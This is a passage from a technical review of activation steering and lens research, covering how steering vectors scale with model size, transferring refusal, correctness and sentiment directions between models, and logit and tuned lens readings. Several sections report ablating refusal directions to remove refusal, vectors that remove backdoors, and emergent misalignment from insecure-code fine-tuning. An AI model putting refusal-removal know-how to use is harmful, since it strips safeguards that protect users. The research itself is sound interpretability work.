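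With those settings, the average effect grew by 0.31 units of log-probability for each doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Over the about four and a half doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that interval runs from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. For comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 4.9 on the same scale. The data are therefore consistent with a substantial rise or a small decline.

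Concept steering also worked in all five of the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested, with effects ranging from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. These models come from different families and received a coarser search, so the results can't establish a trend with size. Wu and colleagues did not rerun the refusal questions, so their results show only that the decline in Llama 2 could be a measurement artefact.

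### Free-form text and sub-billion models

A choice between A and B is also a narrow test of steering. People use chat models to write longer text, where a model can correct itself partway through a steered answer, and it can't do that when it answers with a single letter. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors for sentiment, readability, topic and toxicity, with multipliers from −5 to 5, and scored the summaries automatically.

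The vectors for sentiment, readability and topic worked at every size. In Llama-3.2-1B, steering with a multiplier of 1 raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a multiplier of 2 raised it to 0.79. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27.

Larger models were easier to control, the opposite of the result in Llama 2. In all the models, multipliers beyond about 2 in either direction badly damaged the summaries. The models first invented facts to suit the steered tone, then repeated words associated with the direction as steering got stronger. But the larger models still wrote coherently at strengths that ruined the smaller models' text.

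Braun and colleagues also used raw multipliers and chose layers by rule of thumb, so their comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the Llama 2 study. However, if steering were just weaker in the larger models, both the control and the damage should have been lower. Weaker steering could produce more control with less damage only if the smaller models were already being steered beyond their optimal strength. That seems unlikely at moderate multipliers, at least for the 1B Llama, whose sentiment score was still rising at a multiplier of 2.

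Braun and colleagues suggest that the extra layers of a larger model absorb the intervention without disrupting the text. Ali and colleagues use the same extra layers to explain why steering fades. Because this explanation fits either outcome, it doesn't help predict which one will occur.

Steering gave good results for every property except toxicity. On its own, it produced toxic summaries only at multipliers so high that they badly degraded the text, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid such language. Combining the vector with a prompt to write toxically worked at moderate strengths. For the other properties, steering outperformed prompting in small models but only matched it in large ones, because both improved with size and prompting improved faster.

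*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compares steering in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa tried to steer each model towards a particular next word in 23 families of simple questions. The number of steerable families rose from 5 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest, and the average gain in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. The number of steerable families levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

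Steering works on some concepts even at 160 million parameters, though on fewer of them and less strongly than in larger models. Part of the difference may be that smaller models have learned less. At the late layers where the logit lens worked best on Gemma-2-2B, it showed the right answer mainly on questions the model answered correctly. When a model can't answer the questions, researchers have little to build a steering direction from. Billa also added the raw difference vectors, so the size of the intervention may have differed between the Pythia models.

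### Three other methods on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested whether three published steering methods work beyond the few models they were first tried on. The tests covered up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the methods uses difference-in-means vectors, so the results are evidence about steering in general more than about the vectors discussed so far.

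The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It rests on the idea that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. At each step, DoLa uses the logit lens to find the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It then scores each plausible next token x by how much its probability has grown since that layer:

score(x) = log(q_final(x) / q_early(x))

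Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. None of the other eight models improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. On FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy, Llama 7B gained five points but Pythia lost three. The original DoLa paper used only first-generation Llama models, and part of its reported gain came from an error in computing the scores.

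Size doesn't explain these failures, because five of the seven models with about 7 billion parameters gained nothing on TruthfulQA, just like the three with about 70 billion. The two that did gain are the oldest in the set, so something in newer training recipes may matter. In several models, Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one does little to separate them. They suspected that a late phase of training on higher-quality text caused this pattern, but OLMo, the one model whose training history they could examine, showed it long before that phase.

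The other two methods try to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. Given several pairs such as "hot, cold", a model can continue the pattern by producing opposites. To make a function vector for this task, researchers add up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for it. They then add the vector to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples. A task vector is simpler because it is just the whole activation at one layer of a prompt with examples. It replaces the activation at the same layer in the new prompt.

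Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each vector's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which the vector reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
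| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Many of the failures with function vectors came from the default settings. A vector built from a few heads can be small compared with the residual stream, so Da Silva and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.5 to 64 and up to 1,024 heads. This search more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90% of the five-example accuracy. The original method assumes that a handful of heads is enough to represent the task, but for capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total. Even after the search, almost a quarter of combinations fell short of half the five-example accuracy. These results are optimistic because they use the best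 setting found for each combination.

Model size helps predict how well task vectors work, but not function vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, while results varied widely among smaller models. For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern across models, apart from widespread difficulty with translation out of English.

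Model family did not reliably predict which models would fail either, and neither did the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size, the type of attention or the other design features the researchers compared. Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained to imitate a larger model, differed sharply from the others internally, with the logit lens showing near-certain predictions even in early layers. The study has little power to isolate a cause because it covers 14 families that also differ in their training data. But it shows that success in two or three models is weak evidence of success in another, even one of similar size.

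### Which behaviours steer, and on which inputs

Difference-in-means vectors also have reliability problems, which depend more on the behaviour than on the model. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors for 40 behaviours, mostly personality traits and attitudes, in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They used multiple-choice questions and seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. At each multiplier, they took the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the other one. Their measure, steerability, is the slope of a line fitted to these differences across the multipliers.

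The slope varied widely between questions, which the average does not show. For several behaviours, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but some vectors worked much better when it was B, and others when it was A. An average over such questions may partly measure how easily a model shifts between letters. Ali and colleagues also used A and B answers and report only averages.

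Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models. The rank correlation between the models' steerability was 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and it fell to 0.59 when the researchers changed the surrounding prompts. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are a small sample, and the larger has only twice as many parameters as the smaller. But if steerability depends this much on the behaviour, a trend measured on refusal alone is weak evidence about steering as a whole.

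Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the training activations that a steering vector would be unreliable, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends the analysis to 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

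Each pair of training examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. The average represents the individual vectors well when they point in similar directions, but may not resemble any of them when they are scattered. Behaviours whose difference vectors agreed more in direction had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

The other sign was how well the two sets of training activations separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this as the distance between the two means divided by the typical spread:

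d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the positive and negative examples along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 2 and the sets overlap only modestly. With the same means but standard deviations of 4, d′ falls to 0.5 and the sets mostly overlap. Steering was again more reliable when d′ was higher.

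Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no kind of prompt clearly outperformed the others, and all seven tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours.

Evidence on whether these signs work elsewhere is mixed. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation track steerability across several model families, even after controlling for the main confounders. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas, 2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures, and found that separation did not predict how well steering worked.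 Bas measured how strongly the model expressed a trait, while Braun measured shifts between two fixed answers, so separation may be a better guide to multiple-choice results than to other behaviour.

Billa found that logit lens accuracy is a more direct predictor of whether steering towards a single word will work. If the lens can read the right word from an intermediate layer, a difference-in-means vector usually works at that layer. Across 24 families of questions, the rank correlation between the lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The best layers for steering factual concepts were late in the network. Steering Gemma-2-2B halfway through the network had no effect on these concepts, although steering at the midpoint worked for refusal in Llama-3.2-1B.

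The lens's accuracy in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters also predicted which concepts would respond to steering in Llama-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A researcher could therefore use a small model to choose which concepts to try in a larger one, though Billa tested this only in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

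## Carrying a direction from one model into another

Billa used a small model to choose which concepts to steer in a larger one. The small model could also supply the steering vector itself, with a linear map fitted to both models' activations on the same texts to convert it for the larger model.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why carrying a direction from one model into another might work. The hypothesis is about two models that share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and learned from the same data. It is that, for some layer in each, a single matrix and a constant offset turn the first model's activations into a close approximation of the second's, on any text like the training data. The argument is that the data determine a common set of features, which each model compresses linearly into a space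 of its own size. A linear map can then undo the first model's compression and apply the second's, except for any feature that the first model has dropped altogether.

Bello and colleagues compared features that others had extracted from Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B and found them roughly linearly related. They also carried steering vectors from the smaller model into the larger. Steered with a vector for dogs, the larger model continued a passage about a new religion with text about a dog-catcher and fleas. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) reports a close linear fit between the activations of two Pythia models, of 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters, with the map explaining 84% of the variance. This is rare evidence from a model with under a billion parameters, but it concerns how well the map fits, not whether steering vectors transfer.

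In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred two kinds of vectors from one model to another: vectors for refusal and vectors that remove a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off). They tried linear maps with an offset and autoencoders, which can also learn nonlinear maps. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and they trained each map on data from the task it was used for. Their results left open whether transfer works between models of very different sizes and how much it depends on the map's training data.

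### What there was to recover in each model

Armstrong and colleagues studied both questions in November 2026 with 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, which give 110 ordered pairs of source and target. They carried three tools from source to target. The first was a refusal direction, built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and tested by addition and ablation. The second was a correctness direction, computed from 50 labelled questions as the average activation on right answers minus the average on wrong ones. Researchers use it to score the candidate answers to a new question and pick the highest, not to steer the model. The third was a probe that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

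Recovery compares the effect of a carried direction with that of the target model's own direction, so it depends on the size of the native effect. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues tried steering strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 times the typical length of the target's residual stream. The working strength is the lowest at which the model's own direction made it refuse at least half of 64 harmless prompts. The accuracy columns show the score without the correctness direction and then with it.

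| Model | Working strength | Harmless prompts refused | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 53% | 37% → 34% | 30% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 77% | 45% → 49% | 29% → 66% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4 | 100% | 52% → 65% | 39% → 72% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.4 | 92% | 52% → 77% | 36% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4 | 57% | 52% → 78% | 40% → 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 20% | 57% → 69% | 39% → 74% |
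| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 99% | 53% → 69% | 34% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 94% | 64% → 85% | 43% → 82% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.1 | 50% | 64% → 89% | 47% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 | 71% | 58% → 82% | 41% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 | 100% | 58% → 93% | 45% → 84% |

Mistral-7B never reached half at any strength, so it served as a source for refusal but not as a target.

The refusal percentages are easy to misread because the five strengths are far apart. Gemma-2-27B barely reached 50% at 0.1, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 100% at the first strength that worked. The working strength better indicates how easily a model can be steered, and it has no clear trend with size. As models get larger, it rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in Qwen and falls from 0.4 to 0.1 in Gemma. These strengths are relative to the length of the residual stream vector, so this comparison is fairer than the one behind the decline in Llama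 2.

The 1B Llama stands out because its own direction never made it refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in a sweep of strengths at three depths. Each of the other nine refusal targets reached at least 88%. The 1B Llama is also one of the two pruned Llamas that gave odd ablation results earlier, so either its size or how it was made could explain the difference.

The two smallest models had trouble with ARC-Challenge, where the 72B model gained 35 points, but not with TruthfulQA, where the 1B Llama gained 43 points, slightly more than the 72B model. Small models can evidently separate right answers from wrong ones along a single direction. Their failure on ARC more likely reflects how little science they know, although cautious wording may also make the true answers on TruthfulQA easier to identify.

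### How much survived the map

Armstrong and colleagues fitted the maps by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients. They first used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including science, law, medicine and programming. They then added unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool deals with: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, candidate answers to 200 questions per test for correctness, and 256 reviews for sentiment. None of these overlapped with the prompts used to define or test the tools.

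The table shows recovery for refusal by addition and for the two correctness tests. The sentiment column gives plain accuracy, which was 89.5% for the targets' own probes.

| Prompts behind the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
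| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions, random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A recovery of 102% means that the carried directions caused slightly more refusals than the target models' own directions. Negative values mean that the model picked answers less accurately with the carried direction than without it. The random directions are a control because they pass through the same map and have the same length when added. Their failure shows that neither the map nor the length of the added direction accounts for the refusals.

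For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to recover an average of 102% of the native effect. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this with five random draws of prompts for each of 100 model pairs, and 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the native effect. The worst run recovered 44%, and most of the weakest runs had the 1B Llama as their target model.

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs in computer programming while being steered with a direction mapped from Qwen2.5-7B. When the map was built from ordinary questions alone, the 70B model listed the jobs as usual. When the task prompts were added to those questions, it gave the same refusal as when it was steered with its own direction.

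Refusal directions transferred equally well regardless of the size gap between source and target. A direction from the 1B Llama steered the 70B Llama with 101% recovery, and one from the 70B steered the 1B with 96%. Transfer between families worked as well as transfer within them. The source model's size did matter on ARC, where the two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more. This is unsurprising, since the correctness direction had barely worked on ARC in those two small models themselves.

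All these refusal figures come from one steering strength per target. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95% with task prompts and 67% without them, so the main result doesn't depend on the choice of strength.

Ablating the direction transferred less completely than adding it. The map from ordinary questions recovered 71% of the native effect, and using task prompts raised this only to 82%. Ablation is a harder test because a single direction estimated halfway up the network has to match the target at every layer, while addition applies it at only one. When Armstrong and colleagues instead carried over a separate direction for each layer, the target models refused 9% of harmful prompts, compared with 8% when the directions came from the target models themselves.

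A technical detail can look like a failure of transfer, as it did in Phi-3-mini. The model still refused 88% of harmful prompts when single directions carried into it were used to remove refusal, compared with 12% when its own direction was used. The map between models works on activations scaled to length one, and Phi's own direction also failed to remove refusal when Armstrong and colleagues computed it from scaled activations.

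### Why a few prompts make such a difference

Ridge regression can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which its training prompts vary. School mathematics problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them has no information about where harmfulness lies in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues express this limit as a formula.

Let x be a source activation and y the target's activation on the same prompt, and suppose that the two models really do correspond linearly, apart from random noise:

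y = G x + b + noise

A perfect map would send the source direction v to G v, which is also the direction the target's own prompts would give on average. To see what ridge regression does instead, put the centred source activations in a matrix X with one row per prompt, and let C = XᵀX. This matrix records how much the prompts vary in each direction. With a penalty λ, the fitted map is, on average,

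T = G S, where S = (C + λI)⁻¹ C

The carried direction is therefore G S v, and the only error comes from S. Along each axis of variation (an eigenvector of C) with eigenvalue s, S multiplies the corresponding part of v by s / (s + λ). Where the prompts vary a lot, this factor is close to 1 and that part of v survives. Where they don't vary at all, it is 0 and that part vanishes. The coverage score is the share of v's length that is left:

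c = ‖S v‖ / ‖v‖

For example, a stream might have two dimensions, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.1 and a penalty of 1. The direction v = (1, 1) has equal components along both axes. The penalty multiplies the first component by 100/101, giving 0.99, and the second by 0.1/1.1, giving 0.09. The vector's length falls from √2, or 1.41, to 0.99, so the score is about 0.70. If G leaves vectors unchanged, the carried direction points about 40 degrees away from the native one.

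If we add prompts that vary along the second axis and raise its eigenvalue from 0.1 to 10, the second part becomes 0.91, the score rises to 0.95, and the error in direction falls to about 2 degrees. A few well-chosen prompts can have this effect because the second eigenvalue started so low.

In general, Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

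sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and grows when G shrinks the direction v much more than others. The bound assumes that the correspondence is linear in the region the prompts cover. As a check, they fitted maps that can bend, and these explained only about 5 percentage points more of the variance than linear ones.

Researchers can compute the score without any labels from the target, and it tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs. For refusal, runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. These cut-offs don't apply to other tools. With the map from ordinary questions, the score for TruthfulQA averaged 0.64, but recovery was 77%. A low score can also be misleading, because scaling v down lowers the score without changing v's direction.

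The score also does not predict which pairs of models will work best. For refusal with the map from ordinary questions, the score's rank correlation with recovery across pairs was −0.05, though recovery ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. The score is useful for judging whether the prompts suffice. To choose a source model, Armstrong and colleagues tested how much each map's predicted activations changed the target's next-word probabilities. Picking the source that changed them least raised average recovery from 54% to 67%.

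Coverage also depends on the form of the prompts. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16%. Those 600 prompts contained only the questions, whereas the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer.

### What a carried refusal direction proves

Armstrong and colleagues treat successful transfer as evidence that the models' refusal mechanisms match, but the 102% result supports only the weaker conclusion that the source model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, which it could do without using that distinction to refuse. A map that fits both kinds of prompt well must send the source's average activation for each kind near the target's. It will then send the source's difference in means close to the target's almost automatically.

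The Mistral-7B results fit this reading. The model rarely refuses, and its own direction produced refusals on only 20% of harmless prompts. But it was one of the sources, and when the map included all the task prompts, even the worst run from any source recovered 67%. Mistral's direction therefore causes refusal more often in other models than in Mistral itself. The models probably share a representation of harmfulness, which each target connects to refusal in its own way.

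The 54% result is better evidence of a deeper match, because that map was fitted without the harmful prompts. The 88% result with prompts from other datasets is evidence of intermediate strength.

Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another also saves no work, because building one only requires labelling prompts as harmful or harmless. Armstrong and colleagues built a direction in each target model from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and it recovered 97% of the effect of the full native direction.

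The other two tools are more useful in practice, because identifying right answers or positive reviews requires real labels. A sentiment probe carried through a map with 10 added unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target model from 10 labelled reviews. With 200 unlabelled questions from each test, the carried correctness direction performed about as well on ARC as one built in the target model from 25 labelled questions.

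### Between base and instruction-tuned models

Armstrong and colleagues also tested four base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They left out refusal because base models don't refuse reliably. When the map included task prompts, transfers among base models and between base and instruction-tuned models recovered 93% to 101% on TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% on ARC.

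Between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, recovery on ARC was 80% from base to instruction-tuned and 92% in the other direction. With ordinary questions alone, recovery fell to 44% and 34%. A model and its fine-tuned version should have much more similar activations than two unrelated models, so the large drop illustrates that a map with poor coverage can fail even when the models match well. These numbers are rough because they come from a single run and only two to four pairs.

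### Where carried directions fell short

The most serious counterevidence is *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. This training can cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, called emergent misalignment. Syed measured one symptom, unwanted code in answers to 115 prompts, and computed a direction from each model's average activations before and after fine-tuning.

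Subtracting a model's own direction removed the code from between 21 and 51 of the 115 answers, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length did almost nothing in three of the four models. Six of the 12 directions carried between models also worked, removing code from between 13 and 46 answers. But for all six, a random vector of the same length produced at least half the reduction. Syed concludes that carried directions disrupt the target model generally rather than specifically correcting its misalignment.

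Length may explain why random vectors became effective in Syed's study. Syed added the mapped vectors without rescaling them to the target's residual stream, so they could have been much longer than the native vectors and disruptive in any direction. Syed also used the final layer and activations from only 115 prompts. Armstrong and colleagues used thousands of prompts, earlier layers and a strength scaled to each target, and their random controls had almost no effect. Syed's result is a good reason to require random controls, but it doesn't show that carried directions are generally unspecific.

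Armstrong and colleagues also cite Agarwal (2026), who found that steering across architectures succeeds for most concepts above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. The two target models below this size that Armstrong and colleagues tested, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% for refusal.

Agarwal's measure may be too blunt to settle the matter. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports win rates of 71.0% for carried directions, 68.0% for the target models' native directions and 65.7% for a baseline, across 20 ordered pairs of five models. The difference between carried and native directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Even native directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, so a threshold at 1.7 billion parameters needs stronger evidence.

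In other studies too, directions tend to transfer only partially when the maps are fitted on general text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on neutral Wikipedia sentences. The carried steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts, as would be expected if the neutral sentences covered those concepts poorly.

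The same study found that probes transferred better than steering vectors. A probe scores an activation by its dot product with a direction w, so carrying one from model A to model B requires the map in the opposite direction. If M turns B's activations into A's, then

w · (M h_B) = (Mᵀ w) · h_B

and the carried probe is Mᵀw. These probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' accuracy above chance. Part of their advantage comes from the scale, because the native probes were already close to perfect. On a measure without that ceiling they kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than the steering vectors in nine of 12 cases. A successful carried probe is therefore weak evidence that the matching steering vector will work.

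*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) shows the clearest loss. It transferred vectors for particular languages from Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B. For Bulgarian, the small model's own vector reached 31% accuracy and the transferred one reached 1%. For Czech, the figures were 42% and 2%. Languages that are more common in web text transferred better, perhaps because the text used to train the map contains very little of the rarer ones.

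Matching layers by relative depth may also cause some loss. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used data to determine which layers correspond in 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method reconstructed each target layer's activations from a band of neighbouring source layers. It was more accurate than one-to-one matching, and the probes and steering vectors it carried between models also worked better.

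### Beyond 72 billion parameters

Armstrong and colleagues tested only models between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and ran the two largest with weights rounded to 4 bits. *VERS* extends the range to larger models in the Qwen3 family. Its direction shortens written reasoning by making the model less likely to double-check its work.

On 400 mathematics questions, the direction cut output length by 30% in the 1.7B source model. After mapping, it cut output length by 32% in the 8B model, 30% in the 30B model and 35% in the 235B model. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer at all three sizes. The mapped direction also shortened output more than difference-in-means directions built inside the 8B and 30B models, which shortened it by 27% and 26%.

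The direction transferred, but the tuned steering strength varied between models, from 0.75 times the activation's length in the 8B and 30B models to 1.5 times in the largest. Steering still reduced accuracy on competition problems in the three larger models, by 3.2, 5.4 and 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 points in the source model.

The 235B model is the largest target in any of these studies, and it uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token. None of the studies carried a direction into a frontier production model.

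## Logit lens, tuned lens and probe readings across families and sizes

Lenses and probes only read a model's activations, so their results are easier to get than steering results, but also easier to misinterpret. In the earlier example of the animal that spins webs, a reading of "eight" predicts the output, while "spider" reveals an intermediate step. A lens may do only one of these well, so the claim that a lens works on a larger model is of little use unless we know which one it does there. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, cautions that a logit lens reading is not guaranteed to do either. Later layers can overwrite the top-ranked word, and information that the model relies on may never rank at the top.

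### Gradual predictions in GPT-2

The examples in *interpreting GPT* came from the largest GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the logit lens often showed nonsense. Later layers showed words of the right type or style, then better guesses, which the remaining layers refined. By the middle of the network, the word the model finally chose usually ranked high already.

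At "an aut", for example, the lens first completed the word as "autoreceptor" and only later as the correct "autoregressive". After "model with 175", where the correct word was "billion", it showed "million" and later a comma, which was the model's final answer. The lens was therefore tracking the model's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong.

Even in GPT-2, the lens missed some information. In a passage that repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word in earlier layers, in a form that the lens did not show at that position.

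nostalgebraist also concluded at first that GPT-2 discards each input token almost immediately, because after one layer the reading looked more like the final output than like the input. Two readers suggested measuring the distance from the input instead. By that measure the jump was far smaller, and some tokens, including the first "plasma", remained well preserved.

### Where the plain lens failed

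A year later, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar to GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues confirmed this in 2023, finding that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

They also measured bias, meaning a tendency of the lens to favour some words over others whatever the text. Let p(v) be the probability that the model's final layer gives to word v, averaged over many texts, and q(v) the same average for the lens. The bias is the divergence between the two:

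D = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

This measure compares the average word frequencies predicted by the lens with those in the model's final output, so an unbiased lens would score zero. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives the words that the model uses about a sixteenth of the probability they have in the final output. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, a 75-fold difference in size, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

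Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes, and the tuned lens has a part to correct each. Later layers may always add roughly the same vector, which the logit lens leaves out and the tuned lens adds back with the constant b. The coordinates may also drift from layer to layer, which the matrix A can reverse. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in every family they tested, and it had much less bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

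A trained lens might predict a model's output by using patterns that the model does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output in Pythia-410M and erased each from the model's activations. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This supports the tuned lens as a predictor of output in a model with under a billion parameters, but it does not show that the lens reveals intermediate steps, since both measurements concern the final prediction.

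A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On ordinary text, its readings were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

These experiments used older models with at most 20 billion parameters. They show that family mattered more than size for the logit lens, which worked on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters but failed on GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. OPT may be an exception, because Belrose and colleagues list only its smallest model among the failures. DoLa, which relies on logit lens readings, later failed on most newer models at both about 7 and about 70 billion parameters.

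### English words in the middle of Llama

The best early evidence on larger models comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They chose prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. To test whether the models used English as an intermediate step, they tracked the probability of both the Chinese word and its English equivalent, "flower".

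The same sequence appeared at all three sizes when the models translated words or filled in blanks. In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the Chinese word overtook it and climbed steeply over the last five layers. Since the correct output was Chinese, a lens that only predicted the output would not be expected to show English.

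Wendler and colleagues did not use the tuned lens, although it predicts the model's output more accurately, because training it to match that output would "optimize away" what they were looking for.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" proposes that Llama's middle layers represent concepts in a form that happens to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. This is a narrower claim than that Llama translates everything into English. A lens can only output words, so it shows the one nearest to the concept.

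English words appeared in the middle layers of Llama 2 models across a tenfold range of sizes, but this did not hold for every model family. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found English words in the middle layers of Mistral-7B but not in those of Qwen1.5, whose training is not centred on English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test to whole sentences and four larger models. For each non-English word a model wrote, they checked whether the English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

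Schut and colleagues suggest that training on more varied languages reduces the effect, which fits Aya, the most multilingual of the four models. They also suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations, but the results give little support for this explanation. Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but the lowest share, and Mixtral has more parameters than Llama in total, though it uses fewer for each token.

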